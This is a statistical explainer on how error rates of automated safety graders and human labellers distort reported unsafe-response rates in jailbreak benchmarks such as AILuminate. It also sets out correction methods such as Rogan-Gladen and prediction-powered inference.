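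The calibration set has 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of the responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. A single reviewer labelled the rest. The ensemble passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labelled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe.

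On the benchmark itself, the reported unsafe rate was 11.08% for the original requests and 18.65% under attack. If the measured error rates held there, neither figure would be possible, because both are below the floor of 37.9% that false positives alone would set. Solving the straight-line formula for the true rate under attack gives

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) ≈ −0.42,

or −42%. Even the most successful category of attack, role-play and templates, had a reported rate of 35.7%, which is still below the floor. For violent crime in the original wording, the reported rate was 1.56%, which corresponds to three flags among 192 responses. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, the ensemble would have flagged about 73 of them if all 192 were safe.

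The previous release had a similar problem. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) used a single language model as the grader and measured that model's errors on 921 items.

| | v0.5 (2025) | v1.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous responses passed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses flagged (lowest possible reported rate) | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Reported unsafe rate, original requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
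| True rate implied by the formula | −18% | −59% |
| Reported unsafe rate, under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| True rate implied by the formula | 19% | −42% |

MLCommons described the v0.5 error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" and planned to lower them for v1.0, but the measured false-positive rate went up. The two calibration sets contain different responses, so the increase doesn't prove that the new grader is worse.

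### Why the figures conflict

The most likely explanation is that the calibration set was harder to grade. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade than responses to ordinary requests, especially when they contain encoded text or stories. The v0.5 figures fit this explanation well, because Goel and colleagues measured the error rates on attacked prompts, and the impossible result appears only for the original, unattacked ones. They also adapted the same language model to grade answers about images, and on unattacked prompts it passed 5.5% of unsafe answers and flagged 9.0% of safe ones. That task was narrower and had its own instructions, so the lower error rates can't be attributed to the absence of attacks alone.

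In v1.0, though, the reported rate is impossible under attack as well, so the attacked responses in the calibration set must have been harder than those in the benchmark. This may be because they came from a different set of requests and a different panel of models, and because the researchers were still refining the attacks when they used them. Maple and colleagues also observed that the human labels varied more with which model produced the response than with who labelled it. For the illustrative grader that flags 1% of short refusals and 60% of long safe answers, the false-positive rate would fall from 36.4% to 12.8% if the share of long answers fell from six in ten to two in ten.

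The "false violating rate" is fairly clearly a share of the safe responses, since according to the paper's discussion section the ensemble judged 37.9% of "non-violating responses as violating". If that sentence is a mistake, the rate could be something else, such as the share of *flags* that are false. In that case 62.1% of the flags would be correct, and the true rate under attack would be about 14%, which is plausible.

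Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if only 100 of the 859 responses were safe, the 95% interval around 37.9% would run from about 28% to 47%. The true interval could be wider because the responses came from just 15 requests, but it would have to be very wide to account for the 1.56%. The researchers also used the 859 labels to choose the ensemble, but this tends to make measured error rates too low, so it can't explain a false-positive rate that is too high. Mistakes by the single human reviewer may have contributed.

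Whatever the cause, the false-positive rate on the benchmark must have been far below 37.9%. If the ensemble flags hazardous responses at least as often as safe ones, the false-positive rate was at most 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on the original requests. Given the measured sensitivity, the true rate of hazardous responses under attack could still be anywhere from zero to 22%.

The difference between the two conditions is uncertain too. MLCommons calls it the "resilience gap" and reports it as 7.57 percentage points. Suppose that 5% of responses were truly unsafe in both conditions, so the jailbreaks had no effect, and that sensitivity was 83.6% throughout. False-positive rates of 7.3% on the original requests and 15.2% under attack would then reproduce both published figures. The jailbreaks probably had some effect, but we can't tell from the published error rates how much of the gap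 is real.

An evaluator can run the same check on any published result. If the reported rate lies outside the range between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity by more than chance would explain, the measured error rates do not apply to the test set. A rate inside the range is only weak evidence that they do apply. For example, the v0.5 rate under attack falls inside the range, but the measured error rates may still be wrong for those responses.

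### Comparison with a reference system

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates. They argue that the benchmark's grades are more dependable because each grade compares a model with a fixed reference model that the same ensemble has graded. The benchmark divides a model's reported unsafe rate by the reference model's. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires a reported rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference model's rate.

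Dividing one model's reported rate by another's cancels out missed cases if the grader misses the same share for both, but false positives pull the ratio towards 1, just as they shrink a relative reduction. Suppose the reference model has a true rate of 2% and another model has 8%, so the true ratio is 4 and the second model should get a "Poor". If the grader has a sensitivity of 83.6% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the reported rates are 11.5% and 15.9%. The ratio falls to 1.4, and the second model gets a "Good". No model could get a "Very Good" in this example, because that requires a reported rate below 5.8%, and even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of about 10%.

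The models stay in the right order in that example, but they may not if the grader's error rates differ between them. If two models both have a true rate of 5%, but the grader wrongly flags 5% of the reference model's safe responses and 15% of the other's, the reported rates are 8.9% and 18.4%. The second model then gets a "Fair" even though it is as safe as the reference.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's errors may vary with the model, the attack, the subject, and the length and format of the response, but they still call the ensemble "sufficiently stable to support relative grading". They publish no error rates for individual models, so outsiders can't check that claim. Three of the larger models had lower unsafe rates under attack than on the original requests. The researchers can't say whether those models resisted the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave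 disguised answers that the ensemble failed to decode.

For the next release, MLCommons plans a larger set of human-labelled responses from more models. This should help, but it does not replace labelling the responses behind the published rates. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly advise evaluating a medical test on the population in which doctors will use it. For a jailbreak benchmark, that means labelling a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, including those that the grader passed, with separate samples for the original and the attacked requests.

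## How far the human labels can be trusted

Labelling a random sample of a benchmark's own responses ensures that the grader's error rates apply to that benchmark, but human labellers make mistakes too. Their labels are measurements with their own sensitivity and specificity, and any errors carry over into every figure that evaluators calculate from the labels.

### Why people give different labels

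Suppose two people label the same chatbot answer about a medicine, and only one marks it unsafe. The other may have clicked the wrong button, or may lack the training to notice that the dose is ten times too high. In both cases there is a correct label, and a second look or a pharmacist can recover it. But if the rubric forbids "medical advice" and nobody has settled whether suggesting tea for a cough counts, there is no correct label until someone decides what the rubric means. Two people who read the rubric the same way may also disagree about whether a dark joke about overdoses is harmful.

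Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for these causes in DICES 350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels, using features such as "model changes the subject", and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The experts counted such replies as safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think these raters have a point, because the policy is unclear about whether changing the subject is enough.

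Some differences between raters followed age or education. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that an unclear policy is hard to separate from a clash of values, since clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it follows.

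Experts also disagree when the question fits the material badly. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted errors into medical answers and had two clinical reviewers judge whether each error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers agreed on 69.2% of 117 cases. Most of the disagreement concerned four kinds of error, such as overconfident wording, that can mislead a patient without changing the treatment. Without those four, agreement was 84%. Leaving out the most disputed cases always raises agreement, but here there is also good reason to think the question caused the disagreement.

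### False positives in the reference labels

When unsafe responses are rare, even a very careful labeller can make a good grader look poor. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 responses are truly unsafe, and that the grader is the one from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The labeller catches every unsafe response but wrongly marks 1% of the safe ones as unsafe.

| | Responses | Flagged by the grader |
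|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe, labelled unsafe | 200 | 180 |
| Truly safe, labelled unsafe | 98 | 5 |
| All labelled unsafe | 298 | 185 |
| Labelled safe | 9,702 | 485 |

A third of the 298 responses that the labeller marked unsafe are actually safe. The grader flags 185 of the 298, so its measured sensitivity is 0.62 instead of 0.90. It was right not to flag 93 of the 113 responses counted as misses. Its measured specificity is still 0.95.

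The calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. If v is the share of the labeller's positives that are correct, then

measured sensitivity = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × false-positive rate.

Here v is 0.67. If 50% of responses were truly unsafe, the same labeller would give a v of 0.99 and a measured sensitivity of 0.89, so the measured sensitivity is too low here because unsafe responses are rare.

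Unsafe responses that the labeller misses distort the grader's measured error rates much less. If the labeller missed 10% of the unsafe responses and never marked a safe one as unsafe, the grader would flag 162 of the 180 labelled positives, which is still 90%. The 20 missed responses would be counted among more than 9,800 labelled safe, and would lower the measured specificity by only about 0.2 points. But they would also lower the apparent true rate from 2% to 1.8%.

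The positive labels are therefore worth checking twice. A second person would have to reread 298 responses instead of 10,000. The recheck should cover every positive label, including those the grader agreed with, which the AI Security Leaderboard's reviewers did not recheck.

### When people and graders make the same mistakes

The assumption that the grader and the labeller make errors independently is often doubtful, because a violent but harmless short story may mislead both a tired reader and a language model. Suppose the grader flags 80% of the 98 responses that the labeller wrongly marked as positive. It then flags 258 of the 298 labelled positives, so its measured sensitivity is 0.87. If it flags all 98, its measured sensitivity is 0.93, which is higher than its true sensitivity. The measured specificity also rises, from 95% to 96%, because those false alarms match the labels and so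 count as correct.

Shared misses inflate the grader's measured catch rate even more. If the labeller makes no false positives but misses exactly the 20 unsafe responses that the grader misses, the grader appears to catch 100% of unsafe responses. This could happen if both mistake an ironic insult for a compliment, or if both fail to recognise a dangerous chemical recipe.

A grader can learn annotators' mistakes during training, as some classifiers did when they learned from human labels to treat African American English as offensive. Annotators can also copy the grader's mistakes if they see its verdicts. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, the annotator worked without seeing the grader's labels. This prevents copying, but the annotator and the grader can still make the same mistake when a text is misleading. More labels from similar people won't reveal these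 shared mistakes. Evaluators need different evidence, such as a specialist's verdict or responses with deliberately inserted errors.

### Agreement figures when one label is rare

Evaluators usually defend their reference labels by reporting how often two people agreed. The table shows how the common measures of agreement change when the same two people label different mixes of responses. Each person has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and their mistakes are independent.

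| True rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Marked unsafe by both, among those marked by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 2% | 96.0% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 31% |

The labellers are equally careful in every row. Raw agreement rises as unsafe responses become rarer, because most of it comes from obviously safe responses. Kappa falls by almost half, because two people who each mark few responses unsafe would agree on most responses by chance. A reader who sees only the 0.46 might wrongly blame the labellers. The low value is still a reason for caution, because when 2% of responses are truly unsafe, about half of those that each labeller marks unsafe are in fact safe.

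PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is a popular remedy. For two labels it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it has the same weakness as raw agreement and is highest in the row where the positive labels are least reliable.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for two annotators, A and B, who labelled 1,050 responses from seven open models. Raw agreement was 92.57%, kappa 0.664 and PABAK 0.851. A marked 161 responses harmful and B marked 103. Together with the raw agreement, these totals imply that both marked 93, only A marked 68, and only B marked 10. Random slips would have split the 78 disagreements more evenly, so A and B probably used different thresholds for calling a response harmful.

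The choice of annotator changes the grader's measured error rates as well. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 163 of the responses. From the published agreement rates, its errors work out as follows:

| Reference labels | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 138/161 = 86% | 25/889 = 2.8% |
| Annotator B | 94/103 = 91% | 69/947 = 7.3% |

Mishra and colleagues note that the grader agreed with A more closely than B did, and they then used it on the full set of 41,944 responses. It flagged 3.66% of them, below the minimum of 7.3% that B's labels imply. It had flagged 15.5% of the human-labelled sample, so that sample must have contained a very different mix of responses.

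### How well people agree about harm

Agreement is lower when people label borderline material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified, and its annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful. Their labels differed on 27.5% of the prompts from the dataset's original labels, which were either human-checked or automatic.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the subject. In *DisaBench* (2026), annotators judged whether responses were harmful to disabled people. They disputed 143 of 525 cases, and kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity, where kappa was 0.09. When they rated the prompts, each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability.

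That pattern is hard to explain by carelessness. *PluriHarms* (2026) provides similar evidence from 100 people who rated 150 prompts chosen to divide opinion. Raters' education and past experience of toxic content helped to explain who disagreed about which prompts. More training in using a rubric might narrow such differences, but it would do so by teaching everyone to apply one group's threshold.

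### Intended and perceived sarcasm

With sarcasm there are two candidates for the correct label, what the writer meant and what readers understood. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected both. They asked Twitter users for sarcastic and sincere tweets of their own, with an explanation of each sarcastic one, and then had three other people label tweets from the collection. The majority label compares with the author's intention like this:

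| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author was sincere | 50 | 322 | 372 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the sarcasm they saw was not intended. A grader that correctly identified every author's intention would appear to have a sensitivity of only 55% against the readers' labels. The readers also agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.36 to 0.39), even though the researchers had matched them by country and gender.

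Such differences can exist even when the totals are similar. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, had people write 7,040 replies to imagined situations. The writers rated 31% of their own replies as sarcastic, and outside readers rated 34% that way. Classifiers nevertheless did better when the researchers trained and tested them on the readers' labels than on the writers'. A grader can look more accurate just because its developers chose the reference that is easier to predict from text.

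People can also recognise the same cues but need different amounts of evidence before they apply a label. Three native Yoruba speakers labelled text for *Yor-Sarc* (2026), and called 31%, 41% and 46% of it sarcastic. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, which is high for sarcasm, but one speaker called about 1.5 times as much of the text sarcastic as another did.

The right reference depends on the purpose. A company searching for users in distress needs to know what the user meant. For a chatbot's own answers, readers' understanding usually matters more, because an ironic warning does harm if people follow it literally. The evaluator then has to decide which readers to ask.

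### What happens to disagreement in the final label

A majority vote removes most labeling errors that are independent. If three people each independently mislabel 1% of safe responses, at least two of them will mislabel the same response only 0.03% of the time. In the worked example, the 98 false positives would fall to about three, and the grader's measured sensitivity would recover to 0.89. But if the 98 are responses that most people misread, the vote removes almost none of them.

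The majority vote also discards the margin, so with the 123 raters in DICES, a 62 to 61 split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups judged some conversations unsafe that the overall majority judged safe. The final labels don't record those judgments, whether or not they had merit.

In adjudication, a further expert or a discussion settles the disputed cases. This can recover a correct answer that the majority didn't know enough to see, and it can expose a gap in the rubric. It doesn't correct cases where everyone made the same mistake, and if the dispute is about values, the final label is just the adjudicator's opinion. Adjudication can also make the labels look more reproducible than they are. Three experts labelled data for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. The paper reports a kappa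 of 0.74 for responses that had originally split them three ways. Three people who each choose a different label have no agreement, so the 0.74 must describe their labels after the discussion. By contrast, the two experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) labelled independently, and the researchers calculated agreement before a third expert resolved any disputes.

Evaluators can also keep every individual label, as *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) does in a competition for models that learn from disagreement. This preserves minority views and shows how much the rate of harmful responses depends on how many annotators must call a response harmful. In Mishra and colleagues' sample, the rate is 8.9% if both must and 16.3% if one is enough. But keeping every label doesn't give developers the single number they need to decide about release, and the spread alone can't show whether a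 lone dissenter was careless or saw something that the others missed.

### Running the same grader twice

A grader can also give different results when it grades the same answers again. Farrow and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on 1,921 pairs of medical answers, each made up of an original and a copy with one inserted error. The grader scored both against a rubric, and the researchers recorded whether the original scored higher, the same or lower. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, then repeated the whole grading on another day with a new account key and no stored results.

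The outcome was the same for 1,669 pairs (86.9%), with a kappa of 0.765. The overall results barely moved, because the 252 changes largely cancelled out:

| Outcome | First grading | Second grading |
|---|---|---|
| Original scored higher | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Same score | 58.6% | 57.2% |
| Faulty copy scored higher | 11.3% | 11.6% |

GPT-4.1 may reverse far fewer than 13% of its individual verdicts. The rubrics have about 11 criteria on average, and the grader judges each one separately for both answers, so a single change among more than 20 verdicts can alter the outcome for a pair. If each verdict had an independent 0.6% chance of changing, about 13% of pairs would contain at least one change.

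In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a more direct test of single labels, repeating an unchanged rubric flipped 5.5% of 200 labels (95% interval 2.8% to 9.6%). The instability may be concentrated in a few items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two graders on 29 tasks at a temperature of 1, which allows more randomness. The graders changed their preferred answer in about 14% of repeats on average, but the median task had a rate of 4% to 6%, and eight tasks per grader exceeded 20%. A few repeat runs can therefore show which responses most need a human reader.

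Stable results can still be wrong. In both of Farrow and colleagues' runs, the grader gave the faulty copy the same score or a higher one in more than two thirds of pairs, largely because the rubrics didn't cover the facts that the errors changed. In another test, the researchers added a criterion for fabricated evidence and gave GPT-4.1 answers that cited 30 real studies published after 2024. It labelled 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated their dates as future dates. Repeating the test would probably produce the same mistakes, since the grader's knowledge cutoff would be the same.

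Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in graders that choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on a measure of agreement between repeated runs, but a grader that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score on that measure. When they showed each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader.

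## Correcting a rate with a human-labelled sample

An evaluator can correct a reported rate without improving the grader. They only need to estimate how often the grader is wrong, using responses that people have also labelled.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The straight-line formula gives the reported rate for any true rate. Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

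In the running example, the reported rate is 6.7%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 95%, so

true rate = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2.0%.

The numerator removes the 5% floor that false positives create. The grader also shrinks differences between rates to 85% of their true size, and dividing by Youden's J reverses this. The corrected rate is right, but the evaluator still doesn't know which 49 of the 67 flags are false.

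Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Researchers commonly used the share of positive tests to estimate how many people had a disease, and the paper showed that this is a bad estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to HIV tests in an East African health study. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, a similar rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. With those error rates, the corrected figure is 2.4%.

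The size of that correction depends on the single false positive among the 32. With no false positives the corrected figure would be 5.7%, and with two it would be −1.0%. Safety evaluators face the same problem when the true rate is low, because a small error in the specificity can be as large as the rate.

Another 19 participants had refused the test, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, then applied the correction, which raised the estimate slightly to 2.5%. Data from automated graders can have similar gaps, because some language models refuse to label harmful text. The same weighting could help if features such as the topic predict which responses are unlabelled.

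The method also extends to graders with more than two labels, such as "refusal", "partial help" and "full help". The evaluator estimates how often the grader assigns each label to items with each true label, arranges these shares in a matrix, and multiplies the grader's totals by the inverse of that matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoids extreme scores on a six-point scale. It gave the third-highest score, "weak accept", to 312 of 1,000 items on average, when the true number was 250. Correction with a calibration set of 200 items reduced this to 265. Each extra category adds error rates to estimate, so rare categories may need merging.

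### Uninformative graders and negative rates

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. A grader with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70% flags 30% of responses whether all of them are unsafe or none are, so its flags contain no information about the true rate. When the sum is slightly above 1, the formula gives an answer but magnifies every error in its inputs. In Fiedler's biology questions, one grader had a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would become about 11 points in the corrected rate.

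A grader that does worse than chance is still usable in principle. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula also works when J is negative, if the error rates are accurate and J is not close to zero.

The formula also returns a negative rate whenever the reported rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. A slightly negative result may be due to chance. If the model in the running example never produced an unsafe response, the grader would flag 50 of 1,000 responses on average, but it could easily flag 40, which would give a corrected rate of −1.2%. A result far below zero, like the −42% implied by the MLCommons figures, means that the measured error rates don't apply to the test set.

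Some researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This avoids publishing an impossible number, but it hides the warning that a negative value provides. It also biases the average upward, because chance errors that would have pulled it down no longer fully cancel those that push it up. An evaluator who makes this replacement should also report the original value.

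Edwards and colleagues suggest also using the formula when nobody has checked the grader, by trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding those that give impossible results. A reader can do this with any published rate. Suppose a paper reports that 10% of responses were unsafe, and the grader probably catches about 90% of unsafe responses. The true rate is about 10% if the specificity is 99%, 6% if it is 95%, and 1% if it is 91%. The reader can rule out any specificity below 90% because it would give a negative rate.

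### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's average on the test set and subtracts the grader's average error on the calibration set. It doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for machine-learning predictions in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Rogan-Gladen estimator for grading.

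Suppose the evaluator in the running example collects 10,500 responses and picks 500 of them at random for people to label. The grader flags 670 of the other 10,000, or 6.7%. The 500 labelled responses turn out like this:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Labelled safe | 25 | 463 | 488 |
| Total | 36 | 464 | 500 |

Each false flag counts as an error of +1, each miss as −1, and each correct label as 0. With 25 false flags and 1 miss in the 500 human-labelled outputs, the average error is (25 − 1)/500, or 4.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 6.7% − 4.8% = 1.9%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the same table to estimate a sensitivity of 11/12 and a specificity of 463/488, and gives a corrected rate of 1.8%.

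The PPI calculation can also start from the human labels. People found 2.4% of the calibration set unsafe, and the grader flagged 7.2% of it. The grader's flag rate was 0.5 points lower on the test set, so PPI lowers the human figure by the same amount, from 2.4% to 1.9%. This treats each drop of one flag as one fewer unsafe response. But about two in three of the grader's flags are false, so the lower flag rate may only reflect fewer false alarms.

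The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate in calibration set + λ × (reported rate in test set − reported rate in calibration set).

If people label a random sample, any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and the best λ is the one that makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues' formula for it is equivalent to

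λ = n / (n + m) × (unsafe share of flagged responses − unsafe share of passed responses),

where n is the size of the test set and m that of the calibration set. Here λ is 0.952 × (11/36 − 1/464), or 0.29, and the corrected rate is 2.4% − 0.29 × 0.5% = 2.26%.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator has this form too, with λ equal to 1/J:

| Method | λ | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.40% |
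| PPI++ | 0.29 | 2.26% |
| PPI | 1 | 1.90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.16 | 1.82% |

PPI is closest to the true 2.0% in this sample only by luck. Chen and colleagues prove that, over many large random samples, the best-tuned PPI++ varies least of the three corrections and Rogan-Gladen varies most. The difference is largest for poor graders because, as J falls towards zero, PPI++ gives the grader less weight and relies more on the human labels, while Rogan-Gladen gives the grader more weight.

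### Multiplying by precision

A shorter correction, which Gao recommends and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses, is to multiply the attack success rate by the grader's precision. The result is the share of responses that are both flagged and truly harmful, so

reported rate × precision = sensitivity × true rate.

In the running example, the shortcut gives 6.7% × 27% = 1.8%, which is too low by a tenth because the grader misses a tenth of the unsafe responses. The shortfall can be much larger, as Gao's four graders show on the 596 HarmBench responses, of which 45.3% were harmful:

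| Grader | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision | Missed, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% | 1.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 29.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 42.6% |

Multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision works for the classifier, which misses few positive cases. It makes the other three rates less accurate, because they were already too low and the multiplication lowers them further. Gao acknowledges that this correction doesn't fix low sensitivity.

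Adding the last two columns gives the true rate in every row. In general,

true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × unsafe share of passed responses.

With the 500 labelled responses above, the corrected rate is 6.7% × 11/36 + 93.3% × 1/464, or 2.25%. This calculation is the Begg and Greenes method from medical testing. If the evaluator applies it to all 10,500 responses instead of the 10,000 in the test set, it gives exactly the same result as PPI++.

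The second term requires human labels for some of the responses that the grader passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no such labels, and even a small share of misses could change its corrected rates a lot. If a grader flags 10% of responses with a precision of 22%, the shortcut gives a rate of 2.2%. But if one in 50 of the passed responses is also harmful, the true rate is 4.0%.

Precision also depends on the true rate, so an estimate from one dataset can be badly wrong for another. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% on Gao's data. Given its error rates, the measured rate for a model with a true rate of 5% would be about 20%. Multiplying that by 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

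Precision describes single responses, so multiplying by it can give the wrong rate in studies that count requests. Suppose a request has three flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is 53%, so multiplying the success rate for such requests by 22% would make it far too low.

### What has to stay the same

All these methods apply something measured on the calibration set to the test set. Lee and colleagues compare what each method requires to be the same in both sets. Rogan-Gladen requires the same sensitivity and specificity, and PPI requires the same average error. The average error depends on the true rate even when the grader doesn't change.

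Calibration sets often contain a higher proportion of unsafe responses than the test set. If the true rate were 2%, a random sample of 500 responses would contain only about ten unsafe ones, so evaluators have good reason to add more. They may also reuse an older set because human labels are expensive.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect in simulations of question-answering. They held true accuracy at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, with the same grader error rates in both. Rogan-Gladen stayed correct on average, but PPI did not. With the error rates from their earlier example, where the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, PPI would be off by 10 points when calibration accuracy is 25% or 75%.

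The running example gives more extreme results. The test set is again 10,000 responses with 670 flags and a true rate of 2.0%, but the calibration sets are no longer random:

- In the *half-unsafe* set, 200 responses are unsafe, of which the grader flags 180, and 200 are safe, of which it flags 10.
- In the *half-flagged* set, people label 500 randomly chosen flagged responses and find 134 unsafe. They also label 500 randomly chosen passed responses and find one unsafe.

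| Method | Half-unsafe set | Half-flagged set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50.0% | 13.5% |
| Reported rate × precision | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| Precision plus misses | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| PPI | 9.2% | −29.8% |
| PPI++ | 16.6% | 3.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0% | −62.5% |

With the half-unsafe set, only Rogan-Gladen is right, and PPI is further from the truth than the uncorrected 6.7%. PPI++, the best of the three corrections on a random sample, does even worse. With the half-flagged set, the formula that adds misses to confirmed flags is right. Rogan-Gladen gives an absurd answer there, because choosing responses by the grader's verdict makes the grader appear to catch 99% of unsafe responses and pass only 58% of safe ones.

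An evaluator can fix the half-flagged set by weighting its responses. Each of the 500 flagged responses represents 1.34 responses in the test set, and each of the 500 passed responses represents 18.66. With these weights, the human labels alone give a rate of about 2.0%, and so do all the corrections except the precision shortcut. Weighting is harder for the half-unsafe set because the weights depend on how many unsafe responses the test set contains, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

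Rogan-Gladen's good result on the half-unsafe set depends on where the 200 unsafe responses came from. If the evaluator collected blatant examples, or took them from an older model, the grader may catch a larger share of them than of the unsafe responses in the test set. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected rate too low. Lee and colleagues list this among the limits of their result, since length, style or the type of prompt can affect the grader differently across datasets.

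Drawing the calibration sample at random from the test set avoids the problem for every method, because the two sets then differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues assume such a sample, which explains why they favour PPI++ while Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen. An evaluator has little reason to use Rogan-Gladen unless they must rely on an existing calibration set with a different share of unsafe responses. In that case they have little alternative, and they need evidence that the grader's error rates on the calibration set also apply to the test set.

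### Errors that vary with style

A single sensitivity and specificity may not be enough if the grader is less accurate on some kinds of response than others. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly flagged 2% of safe formal texts and 10% of safe informal ones. If the calibration set is half formal and half informal, the overall false-positive rate is 6%. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% that writes 20% of its answers informally has a reported rate of 7.9%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the 6%, gives 2.3%. If the informal share rises to 60% and the true rate stays the same, the corrected rate rises to 5.9%. The harmless change of style therefore looks like a loss of safety, and a much greater one in the corrected rates than in the raw rates.

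Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then combining the results. Here that gives 5.0% for formal text, informal text, and any mixture of the two. But each group needs its own human labels, and an evaluator who groups by style, length, topic and model at once soon has groups with hardly any labels.

Regression can handle many features with fewer labels because it estimates the effect of each feature from all the responses together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed a Bayesian version. In it, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat the score as the outcome, and who graded the response as one of several things that might affect it. For a yes-or-no label, a simple model of this kind is

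log-odds of "unsafe" = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the share labelled unsafe divided by the share labelled safe. The grader variable is +1 for the automatic grader and −1 for a human, and the model variable distinguishes two chatbots in the same way. β₁ shows whether the grader is stricter than people overall, β₂ whether one chatbot gets more "unsafe" labels than the other, and β₃ whether the grader is especially strict or lenient with one of them. The evaluator can add length, style or topic in the same way. The Bayesian calculation returns a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single number.

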